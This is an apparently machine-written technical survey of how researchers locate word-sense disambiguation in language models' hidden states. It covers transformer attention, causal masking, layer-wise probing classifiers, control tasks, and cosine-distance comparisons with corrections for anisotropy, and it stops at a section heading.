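# Locating where language models resolve word-sense ambiguity in their hidden states

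## Word senses, hidden states and what it means to locate disambiguation

Word-sense disambiguation is the task of choosing which of a word's meanings fits the sentence it appears in. People do this without noticing, and language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, behave as if they do it too. A model continues "the bank of the river" differently from "the bank raised its interest rates", even though "bank" enters the model as the same vector, or list of numbers, both times. The other words must therefore affect the result somewhere between input and output. Researchers look for where this happens in the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes for each word at each stage of processing.

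Locating disambiguation matters partly for practical reasons, since search and clustering software often treats texts as similar when their vectors point in similar directions. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, point out that this assumes vectors with similar directions have similar meanings. Ambiguous words are also a convenient test of how models combine words in general, because an experimenter can change the context while keeping the word the same, as Rivière and Trott (2025) note in *Start Making Sense(s)*.

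### Homonyms, polysemes and dictionary senses

"Bank" the lender and "bank" the side of a river have the same spelling but, for most speakers today, unrelated meanings. Linguists call this homonymy. They use "polysemy" for words whose meanings are clearly related, such as "lamb" the animal and "lamb" the meat. Some authors, including Jurafsky and Martin (2026) in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, use "polysemy" for both, but the narrower use keeps the two distinct. Most textbook examples are homonyms, but polysemy is more common. *RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021) cites estimates that about 7% of English word forms are homonymous and as many as 84% are polysemous.

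The line between homonymy and polysemy is not sharp, and a word can be both. In "The bank is on the corner", "bank" means a building, a sense related to the lender but not to the river. One common test is whether two meanings share an etymology, and another is whether they are conceptually related. The tests can conflict, since meanings with a common origin sometimes drift apart. Trott and Bergen looked up their words in Merriam-Webster and the Oxford English Dictionary. Both dictionaries give the two meanings of "bat" separate entries and put both meanings of "lamb" under one. The dictionaries differ on "drill" (the tool and the exercise). Neither separates the "novel" of "best-selling novel", a cultural work, from the "novel" of "thick novel", a physical object.

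Deciding how many senses a word has is just as difficult. One test is to join two uses in a single sentence and see whether the result sounds wrong. Jurafsky and Martin's example is "Does Air France serve breakfast and Philadelphia?", which suggests that "serve" has at least two senses. Most researchers instead take their senses from WordNet, a large database that gives each word a numbered list of senses with short definitions. WordNet has eight senses for the noun "bass" and, by the count in *From Word to Sense Embeddings* (2018), 41 for the verb "run". *One Homonym per Translation* (2019) notes that WordNet does not mark which senses are related and which only share a spelling.

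Even lexicographers don't reliably agree on these distinctions. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, gave three lexicographers 363 words in context and a list of WordNet senses for each. All three chose the same sense 35.5% of the time. When the researchers merged closely related senses and rescored the same answers, three-way agreement rose to 63.1%. Any merging will raise agreement somewhat, so they also merged senses at random into groups of the same sizes, which improved their chance-corrected measure of agreement less than half as much. They had chosen hard cases, where strong models' answers had differed from the existing label, so agreement on ordinary text should be a good deal higher. Still, some of the distinctions look impossible to apply consistently. WordNet separates "say" meaning "express in words" from "say" meaning "utter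 aloud", but when a newspaper quotes a scientist, readers often can't tell from the text whether the scientist spoke or wrote.

Whether two senses of a word seem related sometimes depends on the speaker. *ChainNet* (2024) records how WordNet's senses extend one another by metaphor and metonymy, and its annotators had to decide whether the "host" of a party and the "host" of the Communion service are related. One annotator had learned at a Catholic school that the bread "hosted" the Holy Spirit, and so annotated the second sense as a metaphor based on the first.

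A classifier that fails to recover a WordNet sense from a hidden state may be missing a distinction that lexicographers would also miss. Many researchers avoid this problem by using minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the cue, which is the word or phrase that settles the sense. In RAW-C, Trott and Bergen's set of 112 ambiguous words, each word appears in four short sentences, two for each meaning. For example, "fruit bat" and "furry bat" refer to the animal, while "wooden bat" and "baseball bat" refer to the sports equipment. Each word therefore gives four pairs that differ in sense and two equally useful pairs in which the wording changes but the sense does not.

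### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain step by step in another chapter of the textbook. Rivière and Trott pair the sentence "She liked the marinated lamb" with "She liked the friendly lamb".

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Marinated" might well become two or three pieces, but suppose each word is one token, so "lamb" is at position 5. The model then looks up each token in a table with one row for every token in its vocabulary. The row is the token's embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Many models add a second vector that encodes the position; others add position information during attention. The hidden state at position t after layer l is written h(t, l), with layer 0 for the input, so the starting state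 that results for "lamb" is h(5, 0).

At layer 0, "lamb" has the same vector whether the sentence is about marinated lamb or a friendly lamb. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) build their method on this fact in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, reasoning that if the states for one word form are the same at the input and differ later, the difference must come from the context.

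The state then passes through a stack of layers, from a dozen in small models to 96 or more in large ones.

The first is attention, which brings in information from other positions. An attention head multiplies every state by three learned matrices to get three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update "lamb", the head takes the dot product of the query at "lamb" with the key at each position up to and including "lamb", and divides by the square root of the key's length (the number of entries in it). A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

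head(t) = Σ α(t, j) · v(j), over all positions j ≤ t

Here α(t, j) is the attention weight from position t to position j, and v(j) is the value vector at j. If the attention weights from "lamb" are 0.6 to "marinated", 0.3 to itself and 0.1 to the rest, the value vector of "marinated" makes up most of the mixture. A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, then joins their outputs and maps them back to the width of the hidden state.

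Next comes the feed-forward block, a small neural network that works on one position at a time, with the same weights at every position. Neither component overwrites the state. The model adds their outputs to what is already there, a step known as residual addition:

m(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + attention output at t

h(t, l) = m(t, l) + feed-forward output computed from m(t, l)

(The equations leave out the normalisation steps, which rescale one vector at a time and move nothing between positions.) Because each layer adds to the state, whatever it adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Finding the sense of "lamb" in the state after layer 9 therefore doesn't show that layer 9 added it.

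After the last layer, L, the model multiplies h(5, L) by an unembedding matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Training optimizes the model only for this prediction. Jurafsky and Martin remark that the state tends to represent the current token in the early layers and the next token in the highest layers. The final state at "lamb" may therefore represent the token after "lamb" more than "lamb" itself.

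### What a later word cannot change

The sum in the attention formula stops at position t. In a causal model such as GPT or Llama, a mask enforces this by setting the score for every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Attention is also the only component that uses information from other positions. So if two sentences begin with the same tokens, a causal model computes identical hidden states for those tokens at every layer, whatever follows.

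The proof goes up one layer at a time. Suppose the two sentences share their first p tokens. At layer 0, each state depends only on the token and its position, so the states at positions 1 to p match. Suppose they also match after layer l−1, and take any position t up to p. The model computes the query at t, and the keys and values at positions 1 to t, from matching states, so the attention weights and the weighted sum are the same in both sentences. The feed-forward block then receives the same input and gives the same output, so h(t, l) matches too. The same argument applies at each layer up to L, so the next-token prediction at t also matches. The result is exact, apart from tiny rounding differences between runs. The tokens must match, not just the letters, because "bank" and "banks" begin with the same letters but may share no token.

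In any causal model, the state at "bank" is the same vector at every layer in "The bank was muddy" and "The bank was closed", because the sentences differ only after that word. A classifier that sees only this state cannot tell the two senses apart. The same is true of "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", a pair from Scott and colleagues, where the first six words are identical. A causal model can therefore resolve the sense only at the cue, such as "muddy" or "money", or later, where attention can still draw on the unchanged state at "bank".

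What that state contains in the meantime is an open question. Jurafsky and Martin discuss a similar case, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", where "it" refers to the chicken if the next words are "was too tired" and to the road if they are "was too wide". They suggest the state at "it" might carry aspects of both. The state at "bank" might likewise mix the two senses, or lean towards the more common one.

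In "the marinated lamb" and "the friendly lamb", the cue comes before the noun, so the hidden state at "lamb" can differ between the two phrases from layer 1 onwards. Because Rivière and Trott studied causal models, they kept only the nouns in RAW-C and dropped the verbs, whose cues come afterwards, as in "broke the promise". This left 504 of the 672 sentence pairs.

The lamb pair and the bank pair differ in more than word order. "Lamb" is a polyseme and "bank" a homonym, so a contrast between their results could come from either difference. Also, most cues only make one sense more likely, without ruling out the other. "Muddy" makes the river sense of "bank" much more likely, but a financial bank can have a muddy floor, and a council can close a riverbank for repairs.

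A bidirectional model, such as BERT, has the same layers without the mask. Each position attends to the whole sentence, so "muddy" can affect the state at "bank" as early as layer 1. Jurafsky and Martin explain that removing the mask requires different training, because predicting the next word is trivial when the model already has it as input. BERT instead learns to predict words that are hidden from its input. These differences make it risky to compare the two kinds of model. Marques and colleagues warn that a word early in a sentence has less context available in a causal model, so weaker separation between its senses does not by itself show that the model is less sensitive to context.

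### Decodable, separated, used

Saying where a model resolves an ambiguity means identifying a hidden state h(t, l) by its position t and layer l. Researchers make three different claims about such a state, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The sense is decodable at h(t, l) if a classifier, trained on states with known senses, can read the sense from new ones better than chance. It is separated if states for different senses lie further apart than states for the same sense. This needs no training, only a measure of distance, usually cosine distance:

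distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The comparison with same-sense pairs is essential. The states at "lamb" after "marinated" and after "friendly" would differ even if "lamb" had only one meaning, because the word before it has changed.

The model uses the sense if its output depends on the difference between the states. A researcher could test this by replacing the state at "lamb" in the "marinated" sentence with the one from the "friendly" sentence. If the predicted continuation moved from cooking towards farmyards, that would be evidence that the model uses the sense.

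A classifier can identify a word's sense perfectly from hidden states that cosine distance barely separates by sense. In a simplified example, each state has 768 numbers, as in BERT, and each number is either +1 or −1. The sense determines one number, while the other 767 vary like coin flips with the rest of the sentence. A classifier that uses the right number is always correct. But the average cosine distance is about 0.999 between states with the same sense and 1.001 between states with different senses, a gap that would be easy to miss in a small sample. Real hidden states don't vary this way, but the same reasoning applies because cosine distance combines every dimension, while a classifier can rely on the few that carry the sense.

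Whether the model uses this information is a separate question. Later layers may not use information that a classifier finds easily, or they may amplify a difference too small to show up in the distances. More generally, Marques and colleagues point out that a probing classifier's success shows that information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

It might seem enough to compare the model's predictions directly. The usual measure is KL divergence, which for two next-token distributions P and Q is

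D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) log (P(i) / Q(i)), over all tokens i in the vocabulary

A large divergence between the predictions after "the marinated lamb" and "the friendly lamb" shows that the model responded to the change of cue, but not which state carried the difference. Even if the state at "lamb" held no trace of the sense after layer 3, an attention head in layer 10 could still copy it directly from "marinated". To find out whether the output depends on one particular state, a researcher has to change that state and run the rest of the model again.

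## Training classifiers to read the sense from each layer

Researchers usually test whether a word's sense can be read from a model's hidden states by training a probe, a small classifier, on each layer. They plot accuracy by depth and often take the layer with the highest accuracy to be where the model represents the meaning best. The curves differ widely between models. The best layer is near the top in BERT and about a third of the way up in Llama 2. In one of Google's Gemma models, probes are less accurate on the middle layers than on the early ones.

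### From labelled sentences to a curve

The procedure starts with sentences in which people have labeled the sense of a word. Suppose a researcher has 200 sentences containing "bank", each labeled "lender" or "riverside". The researcher runs every sentence through the model without changing its weights and saves the hidden state at "bank" after each layer. If the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, researchers usually average the pieces' hidden states. A model with 24 layers gives 25 sets of 200 vectors, counting the input embeddings as layer 0.

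For each layer, the researcher fits a classifier on some of the vectors, say 150, and tests it on the other 50. A linear probe learns a matrix A, with one row per sense, and a vector b:

P(sense) = softmax(A · h(t, l) + b)

A nearest-neighbour classifier learns only one vector per sense, the average of that sense's training states. It assigns a new state to the sense whose vector is closest by cosine similarity. Both kinds of classifier give one accuracy figure per layer.

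The range of senses the classifier can choose from matters more than it seems to. With a thousand senses belonging to hundreds of words, the classifier can rule out most of them just by recognising the word, which doesn't help when all the options are senses of "bank".

### Where the labels come from

SemCor, which is decades old, is the largest collection of English text labelled by hand with WordNet senses. *LMMS Reloaded* (Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados, 2022) reports that SemCor's 226,695 labelled words cover only 16.1% of the senses in WordNet. The labels also use WordNet's very fine sense distinctions.

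*Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues, 2021) introduced CoarseWSD-20, a dataset built to avoid those distinctions. It covers twenty nouns with two to five senses each, such as "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine. The labels come from Wikipedia's links, so "crane" is labelled as the bird where an editor linked it to the article on the bird. Each noun has between 110 sentences ("digit") and 9,240 ("pitcher"). People labelled at least 96% of a sample correctly for every word except "bass" and "club".

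Each item in Word-in-Context is a pair of sentences containing the same word, and the task is to decide whether the word means the same thing in both. This requires no list of senses. Random guessing scores 50% and people score about 80%. Liu, Kong and colleagues used 638 pairs for tuning and 1,400 for testing in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them* (2024).

### What the curves look like

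Aina, Gulordava and Boleda (2019), in *Putting words in context*, studied an LSTM, a type of network older than the transformer that reads one word at a time and carries a running state. Their LSTM had three hidden layers and read text in both directions. Instead of sense labels, they used substitutes that people had suggested for a word in its context, such as "program" and "series" for "show" in one sentence and "exhibition" in another. They trained a probe to predict the average embedding of those substitutes and scored it by the cosine similarity between its prediction and the actual average.

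The probe's predictions had similarities of 0.61, 0.60 and 0.58 to the average of the substitutes in layers 1 to 3, so depth hardly mattered. The score of a probe for the word's own embedding dropped from 0.84 to 0.64. But the word's embedding, with no probe and no context, already had a similarity of 0.45 to the average of the substitutes, so context contributed much less than 0.61 suggests. The researchers also split the data by sentence rather than by word, so the probe could have learned the usual substitutes for words that appeared in both the training and test sets.

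Aina and colleagues then probed the states that the LSTM uses to predict a word before reading it. The scores for the substitutes in these states rose with depth, from 0.36 to 0.41. They took this to mean that lower layers deal more with the word the model has just read and higher layers more with the word it is about to predict. The same idea comes up again with Llama.

In BERT, the upper layers identified word senses more accurately than the lower ones. The 2021 study by Loureiro and colleagues built a vector for each sense from SemCor and tested each layer on 14,645 labelled words from another corpus. *LMMS Reloaded* repeated this with 14 models, all of which can use words on both sides of the ambiguous one. The table gives F1 scores for four of these models, each with 24 layers. F1 equals the percentage correct when the classifier labels every word.

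| Model | Layer 0 | Best layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 53 | 75 (layer 23) | 72 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 53 | 75 (layer 15) | 71 |
| XLNet-Large | 51 | 73 (layer 8) | 68 |
| ALBERT-XL | 54 | 71 (layer 12) | 64 |

The final layer was not the best one in any of the 14 models.

Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann (2024), in *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers*, trained separate probes on the attention output, the activations within the feed-forward block and the final output of each layer in a 12-layer BERT, for a total of 36 positions. On short sentences like "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", where the ambiguous word always comes second, probes on the middle and upper layers were the most accurate. (A causal model would have the same state at "newspaper" in every sentence that starts with "The newspaper".)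 On longer sentences from news and Wikipedia, accuracy was about the same throughout the model.

Vijayakumar and colleagues conclude that the pattern in short sentences doesn't generalise across word positions and context lengths. They may be right, but their datasets also differ in genre and in how evenly the senses occur, and they suspect that uneven labels flattened the curve. They tried to correct for this with a subset containing one sentence per sense, but the probes did very badly on it. This is unsurprising, because a sense in the test set then has no example in the training set unless two words share a label.

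Liu and colleagues tested Llama 2, a causal model with 32 layers, on Word-in-Context. They measured the cosine similarity between the word's hidden states in the two sentences, without training a classifier, and answered "same meaning" if it exceeded a threshold they chose separately for each layer. Accuracy peaked at 63.6% in layer 11 and then declined. BERT-Large reached 71.0% on the same test in layer 22.

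Part of that gap comes from Llama's causal mask, which left it little or no context when the word came early in its sentence. Verbs were affected most, with 58.7% accuracy against 66.8% for nouns, and 19.2% of the target verbs were the first word of their sentence. So Liu and colleagues gave Llama each sentence twice in a row and read the word's state in the second copy, where attention could reach the whole first copy. Accuracy rose to 68.1%, and the best layer was now layer 8.

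The Gemma result is in an appendix to *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026), which mainly examines how far hidden states reflect a text's wording rather than its meaning. One of its tests uses three sentences: "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", a paraphrase ("The building contains the parked motorcycle"), and a distractor that replaces "inside" with "outside". The model passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Models often failed, and although later layers did better, no layer was free of the problem.

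To see whether single words showed a similar pattern, they trained a linear probe on SemCor at each layer of Gemma 3 12B, using only the 1,000 most frequent senses. Accuracy fell in the middle layers and partly recovered afterwards, but it was never higher in the later layers than in the early ones. Results were similar for the base model and the version trained to follow instructions.

### Why the curves disagree

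In Llama 2, the best layer for reading a word's sense depends on which token's state is used. Liu and colleagues also put each sentence into a prompt that asked what the word meant "in one word", followed by a colon, and compared the states at the colon. Accuracy now reached 72.7%, at layer 21. When they used the token just before the ambiguous word in the doubled sentences, accuracy rose with depth instead of peaking early. The model and the sentence pairs were the same throughout. The claim that Llama 2 represents word meaning in its lower layers therefore applies to the state at the word itself, and the upper layers still hold a good deal of information about the meaning at positions where the model is about to produce a word.

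The training objective probably matters too. BERT is trained to fill in hidden words, which rewards keeping information about the current word up to the top layer, whereas Llama is trained only to predict the next word. Liu and colleagues favour this explanation. The doubled sentences support it, because Llama's best layer stayed low even when the whole sentence was available. The objective can't be the only factor, though, because RoBERTa-Large was also trained to fill in hidden words, and its best layer was 15, compared with 23 for BERT-Large.

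The peaks may be too indistinct to support even that comparison. RoBERTa-Large scored between 73 and 75 at every layer from 8 to 23, so calling layer 15 the best tells us very little. Small test sets make the best layer even harder to identify. With 1,400 pairs and an accuracy near 65%, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so gaps of a point or two between neighbouring layers could easily be due to chance.

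Changing the classifier can also change which layer performs best. Hidden states tend to point in similar directions (anisotropy), so Liu and colleagues standardised them before measuring similarity. Without that step, the best layer moved from 11 to 6 for the original sentences and from 21 to 28 for the prompt.

The task may explain most of the drop in Gemma's sense accuracy in the middle layers. The probe had to pick one sense out of 1,000, so it had to recognise the word as well as the sense. In the same paper, Rizwan and colleagues trained other probes to recover the token from each layer of several models. These were very accurate in the early layers, least accurate around the middle, and somewhat more accurate again later, which is similar to the pattern for senses. A probe that could no longer distinguish "bank" from "bench" in the middle layers would get the sense wrong even if the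 hidden state still separated the two meanings of "bank" perfectly.

*LMMS Reloaded* reports evidence of this effect in other models. Loureiro and colleagues ran their classifier in two ways, choosing either among the given word's senses or among all the senses they had. The best layers were consistently lower when it chose among all senses, which they attribute to information about the word's form in the lower layers. Rizwan and colleagues explain the Gemma curve differently, suggesting that later states represent the sequence as a whole more than the individual token. The two explanations are compatible. Rerunning the Gemma probe with only the correct word's senses as options would show how much of the dip reflects lost information about meaning.

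### High scores that have little to do with sense

Most words have one sense that is much more common than the others, so a classifier can do well by always choosing it. For example, the CoarseWSD-20 test set has 72 sentences for "yard", 61 with the more common sense and 11 with the sailing sense, a spar that holds up a sail. Always choosing the more common sense gets 61 of the 72 right, or 84.7%. A probe that scores 85% at layer 10 may therefore have learned nothing about the difference between the two senses, and a score of 86.1% is only one sentence better.

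The scores that the 2021 study reports for "yard" show how misleading accuracy can be. The counts below follow from its percentages.

| Method | Common sense (of 61) | Sailing sense (of 11) | Accuracy | Average over the two senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the common sense | 61 | 0 | 84.7% | 50.0% |
| FastText | 61 | 7 | 94.4% | 81.8% |
| BERT-Base, nearest neighbour | 44 | 11 | 76.4% | 86.1% |
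| BERT-Large, nearest neighbour | 53 | 11 | 88.9% | 93.4% |

BERT-Base has lower overall accuracy than a classifier that ignores its input, but it found every sailing sentence and easily beats that baseline when both senses count equally. Studies should report accuracy both overall and with the senses weighted equally, next to the score for always choosing the most frequent sense. On a standard benchmark of 7,253 words with WordNet senses, that baseline gets 64.8%, against 73.5% for a nearest-neighbour classifier on BERT-Large. Using BERT therefore adds nearly nine points, which is respectable but much less impressive than 73.5% seems without the baseline.

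A probe can also memorise words. If "bank" usually means the lender in the training data, a probe that recognises "bank" can predict "lender" every time. Where the task allows it, the best remedy is to test on words that never appeared in training. This works for Word-in-Context, where the answer is always "same" or "different", but not for a probe that names senses, because a new word has senses the probe wasn't trained on.

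Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure memorisation. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can learn them only by recognising the words and memorising what goes with each. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

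They tried this with parts of speech on ELMo, an LSTM-based model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's higher control score shows that it can memorise much more, though the two probes did about equally well on the real task. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, didn't reliably help.

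Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the first layer's small lead came from word identity being easier to read there. Gemma's early layers might score well for the same reason, and Rizwan and colleagues describe no baseline or control task for their sense probe that would show whether they do.

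Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the check on whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) exposed a weakness in this measure. When it compared ordinary probes with a method that prompts the model for the answer, the prompting method had the lowest selectivity, which conflicted with the paper's other results. Hewitt and Liang assume that hidden states contain no information about the control task's random labels. This isn't quite true, because each label depends only on the word, and hidden states contain the word's identity. A layer can therefore have low selectivity because the word is easy to read there, even if the sense is just as easy to read. A selectivity curve for Gemma would partly reflect how easily token identity can be read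 at each layer, so researchers should plot accuracy on both the sense task and the control task instead of only the difference.

The method also fails for a dataset about one word, because every "bank" would get the same random label. The alternative is to shuffle the labels among the sentences. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a version of this on artificial tasks, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. On that task, the accuracy of probes with shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of 50%, while probes with the real labels reached nearly 100%. Shuffling is a good check for mistakes in the set-up, but it wouldn't catch a probe that had learned a real pattern unrelated to the question.

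The irrelevant feature that a word-sense probe is most likely to learn is the topic of the sentence. Sentences about riverbanks tend to mention water, fish and mud, and a hidden state at "bank" may contain traces of all of them. A probe could learn to recognise fishing without using the meaning of "bank". FastText, a classifier that averages fixed vectors for the words and word pieces in the sentence, had a mean accuracy of 93.8% on CoarseWSD-20, compared with 94.0% for the nearest-neighbour classifier on BERT-Base. These accuracies alone give little reason to think that BERT's layers were doing anything with the word. But when all senses counted equally, BERT-Base scored 94.5% and FastText 84.9%, so BERT's states do seem to contain something more than FastText could use.

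Researchers can check whether a probe relies on topic by testing it on sentences whose topic suggests the wrong sense, such as "The fisherman paid his wages into the bank". Minimal pairs also help, though the probe may still detect the cue that differs between them rather than the sense. Another check is to run the same probe on a different word in the sentence. If it reads the sense of "bank" equally well from the state at a word such as "was", then the information is available throughout the sentence, and finding it at "bank" is weak evidence of where the model resolved the ambiguity.

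Layer 0 provides a baseline for all of these experiments because the other words haven't affected the state yet, so a probe's score there can't come from disambiguation. In *LMMS Reloaded* that baseline was between 51 and 54 for the four large models, presumably because some words had only one possible sense and others were lucky guesses. BERT-Large's best score of 75 is therefore a gain of 22 points. The baseline could be much higher for a probe that chooses among 1,000 senses, since a probe that can identify the word can already pick its most common sense. Running the probe on a copy of the model with random weights gives another baseline. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) notes that even random features give a probe a significant amount of information.

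### What a probe cannot show

A probe that passes all these checks shows that the sense is decodable, but the probe may still have done some of the disambiguation itself. Suppose an attention head in BERT copies "muddy" into the state at "bank" and no later layer uses it. A probe trained on enough labelled examples can learn that "muddy" goes with rivers. It would then predict the correct sense from a state in which the model had only stored both words. More powerful probes can learn such associations more easily, which is one argument for linear probes, but Belinkov describes an unresolved disagreement about how complex a probe should be. Some researchers favor the simplest probe, while others argue that only the most complex one gives a good estimate of how much information is present. One compromise is to report accuracy together with a measure of the probe's complexity.

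A probe can also fail at a layer where the hidden state does contain the sense, either because the probe had too few training examples or because the sense is in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

The bigger limitation, as Belinkov explains, is that the probe and the model are trained separately, and nothing in the procedure connects the probe's output to the model's own prediction. He describes an experiment he co-authored that trained models on data where a property never varied and so couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' states, so models can evidently encode information that doesn't help with their task.

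*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this more directly by removing a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's representations and measuring how much worse BERT became at predicting words. The drop in performance didn't correlate with how easily probes could read the property, which suggests that probe accuracy is a poor guide to what the model uses. But Belinkov also cites a study in which models relied more on properties that were easier to extract, so the relationship may depend on the property or the task. For word senses, a probe can't show which layer's information the model uses. If the sense is decodable with 75% accuracy at layer 20 and 65% at layer 8, the model may still have used it at layer 8.

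## Comparing the same word in two contexts by distance

Measuring cosine distance avoids the risk that a trained probe does some of the disambiguation itself. A researcher runs the model on two sentences containing the same word and computes the distance between the word's two hidden states after every layer. With the minimal pairs in RAW-C, the researcher can check at each layer whether "bat" in "fruit bat" is closer to "bat" in "furry bat" than to "bat" in "wooden bat".

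### Human ratings as a yardstick

The senses of "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "baby lamb" are more closely related than the senses of "atmosphere" in "hostile atmosphere" and "gaseous atmosphere". To measure such differences, Trott and Bergen asked 77 students to rate how related two uses of a word were, from 0 ("totally unrelated") to 4 ("same meaning"). The median rating was 4 for same-sense pairs, 2 for different senses of a polyseme and 0 for different senses of a homonym. On average, a student's ratings correlated at 0.79 with the mean of the other students' ratings.

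They then measured cosine distances in BERT and ELMo. Same-sense pairs were closer than different-sense pairs by about 0.10, but neither model reliably placed the senses of homonyms further apart than those of polysemes. The correlation between distance and mean rating was −0.58 for BERT and −0.53 for ELMo (negative because greater distance should go with lower relatedness). To see how much of the variation in ratings the distances could explain, they fitted a regression:

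relatedness = b₀ + b₁ · distance in BERT + b₂ · distance in ELMo + error

The distances alone explained 37% of the variance. A regression that used only the dictionary labels (same or different sense, homonym or polyseme) explained 66%, and one that used both labels and distances explained 71%. The distances therefore captured some gradation that the labels missed, but they were a poor substitute for the labels.

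The distance regression predicted too little relatedness for same-sense pairs and too much for different-sense homonyms. Trott and Bergen suggest that people have fuzzy categories for senses, which shrink differences within a sense and exaggerate those between senses. That may be true, but any imperfect measure of sense would produce similar errors, because regression on a noisy predictor makes predictions that are too close to the average. Rivière and Trott later applied the same approach to causal language models.

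Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024), in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, built a similar dataset and compared layers. The dataset has 812 sentence pairs for 102 nouns, such as "Compró el aceite de oliva" (olive oil) and "Compró el aceite de motor" (motor oil), with ratings from 131 native speakers. They tested only bidirectional models because the cue usually follows the noun in Spanish. Their main model was BETO, a 12-layer Spanish BERT.

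Of all the layers in BETO, layer 6 gave the best fit when distance alone was used to predict whether a word had the same sense in two contexts. Distances at layer 12 best predicted the human ratings, explaining 36% of the variance, but layer 7 already explained 35%. So the senses were most distinct around the middle of the model, and the match with human ratings hardly improved after that. The match also stayed well below the agreement between people, with a correlation of 0.61 in absolute value against an average of 0.77 for individual raters.

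Across 12 models, the match with human ratings rose and then levelled off in the BERT and RoBERTa families, but rose and then fell in the ALBERT family. Rivière and colleagues describe this comparison as exploratory, and the differences were much weaker in English models. Distances matched human ratings better when each sentence ended with a full stop, and larger models did better only with the full stops. Adding a full stop doesn't change which kind of oil someone bought, so these distances must depend on more than sense.

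### When unrelated words look alike

A cosine distance of 0.05 can be small in one layer and large in another. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. If hidden states pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. This is anisotropy, and Ethayarajh corrects for it by subtracting the average for random words at the same layer:

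adjusted similarity = similarity between two uses of the word − average similarity between random words

The following table applies the correction to two layers with invented numbers.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, similarity | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| "Bank", same sense, similarity | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| "Bank", different senses, similarity | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Same sense, adjusted | 0.40 | 0.07 |
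| Different senses, adjusted | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Gap between same and different | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Gap divided by distance between random words | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Before the correction, the two senses of "bank" look nearly identical in layer 11, with a similarity of 0.95. After it, their similarity is only 0.05 above that of random words. But the correction subtracts the same number from same-sense and different-sense pairs, so the gap between them doesn't change. Layer 4 still seems to separate the senses better than layer 11, with a gap of 0.10 versus 0.02. Dividing each gap by the distance between random words (0.70 in layer 4 and 0.10 in layer 11) reverses the order. Neither scale is obviously correct, so a claim about which layer separates senses "most" should specify which one it uses.

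Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced anisotropy to a handful of numbers in each hidden state. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each dimension, so they could calculate how much each dimension contributed:

contribution of dimension i = uᵢ · vᵢ / (|u| |v|)

In two late layers of XLNet, a single dimension out of 768 contributed over 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. Such "rogue" dimensions also determined which tokens looked more alike. In BERT's layer 11, similarities computed without one dimension explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original similarities. In early layers, removing dimensions usually made little difference.

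Suppose two states are (10, 1, 1) and (10, −1, 1), and only the second dimension reflects the word's sense. Their cosine similarity is 100/102, or 0.98, so their distance is 0.02. If the first dimension averages 10 across many tokens and the others average 0, subtracting the averages gives (0, 1, 1) and (0, −1, 1), and the distance becomes 1. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardisation, which subtracts each dimension's average and then divides by its standard deviation. After standardisation, similarities matched human judgments of word similarity more closely, and the apparent loss of quality in later layers disappeared.

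A small raw distance in a late layer is weak evidence that the model has lost the distinction between a word's senses. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual dimensions to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions, although the mismatch was milder in BERT's last layer. Scott and colleagues found that the distance between senses grows until the middle layers and then partly shrinks, while the predictions keep diverging.

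The rogue dimensions correlated strongly with token position and punctuation. This might help explain the effect of the full stops in the Spanish study, whose description of its method does not mention standardising the hidden states.

### Twenty-one models in two languages

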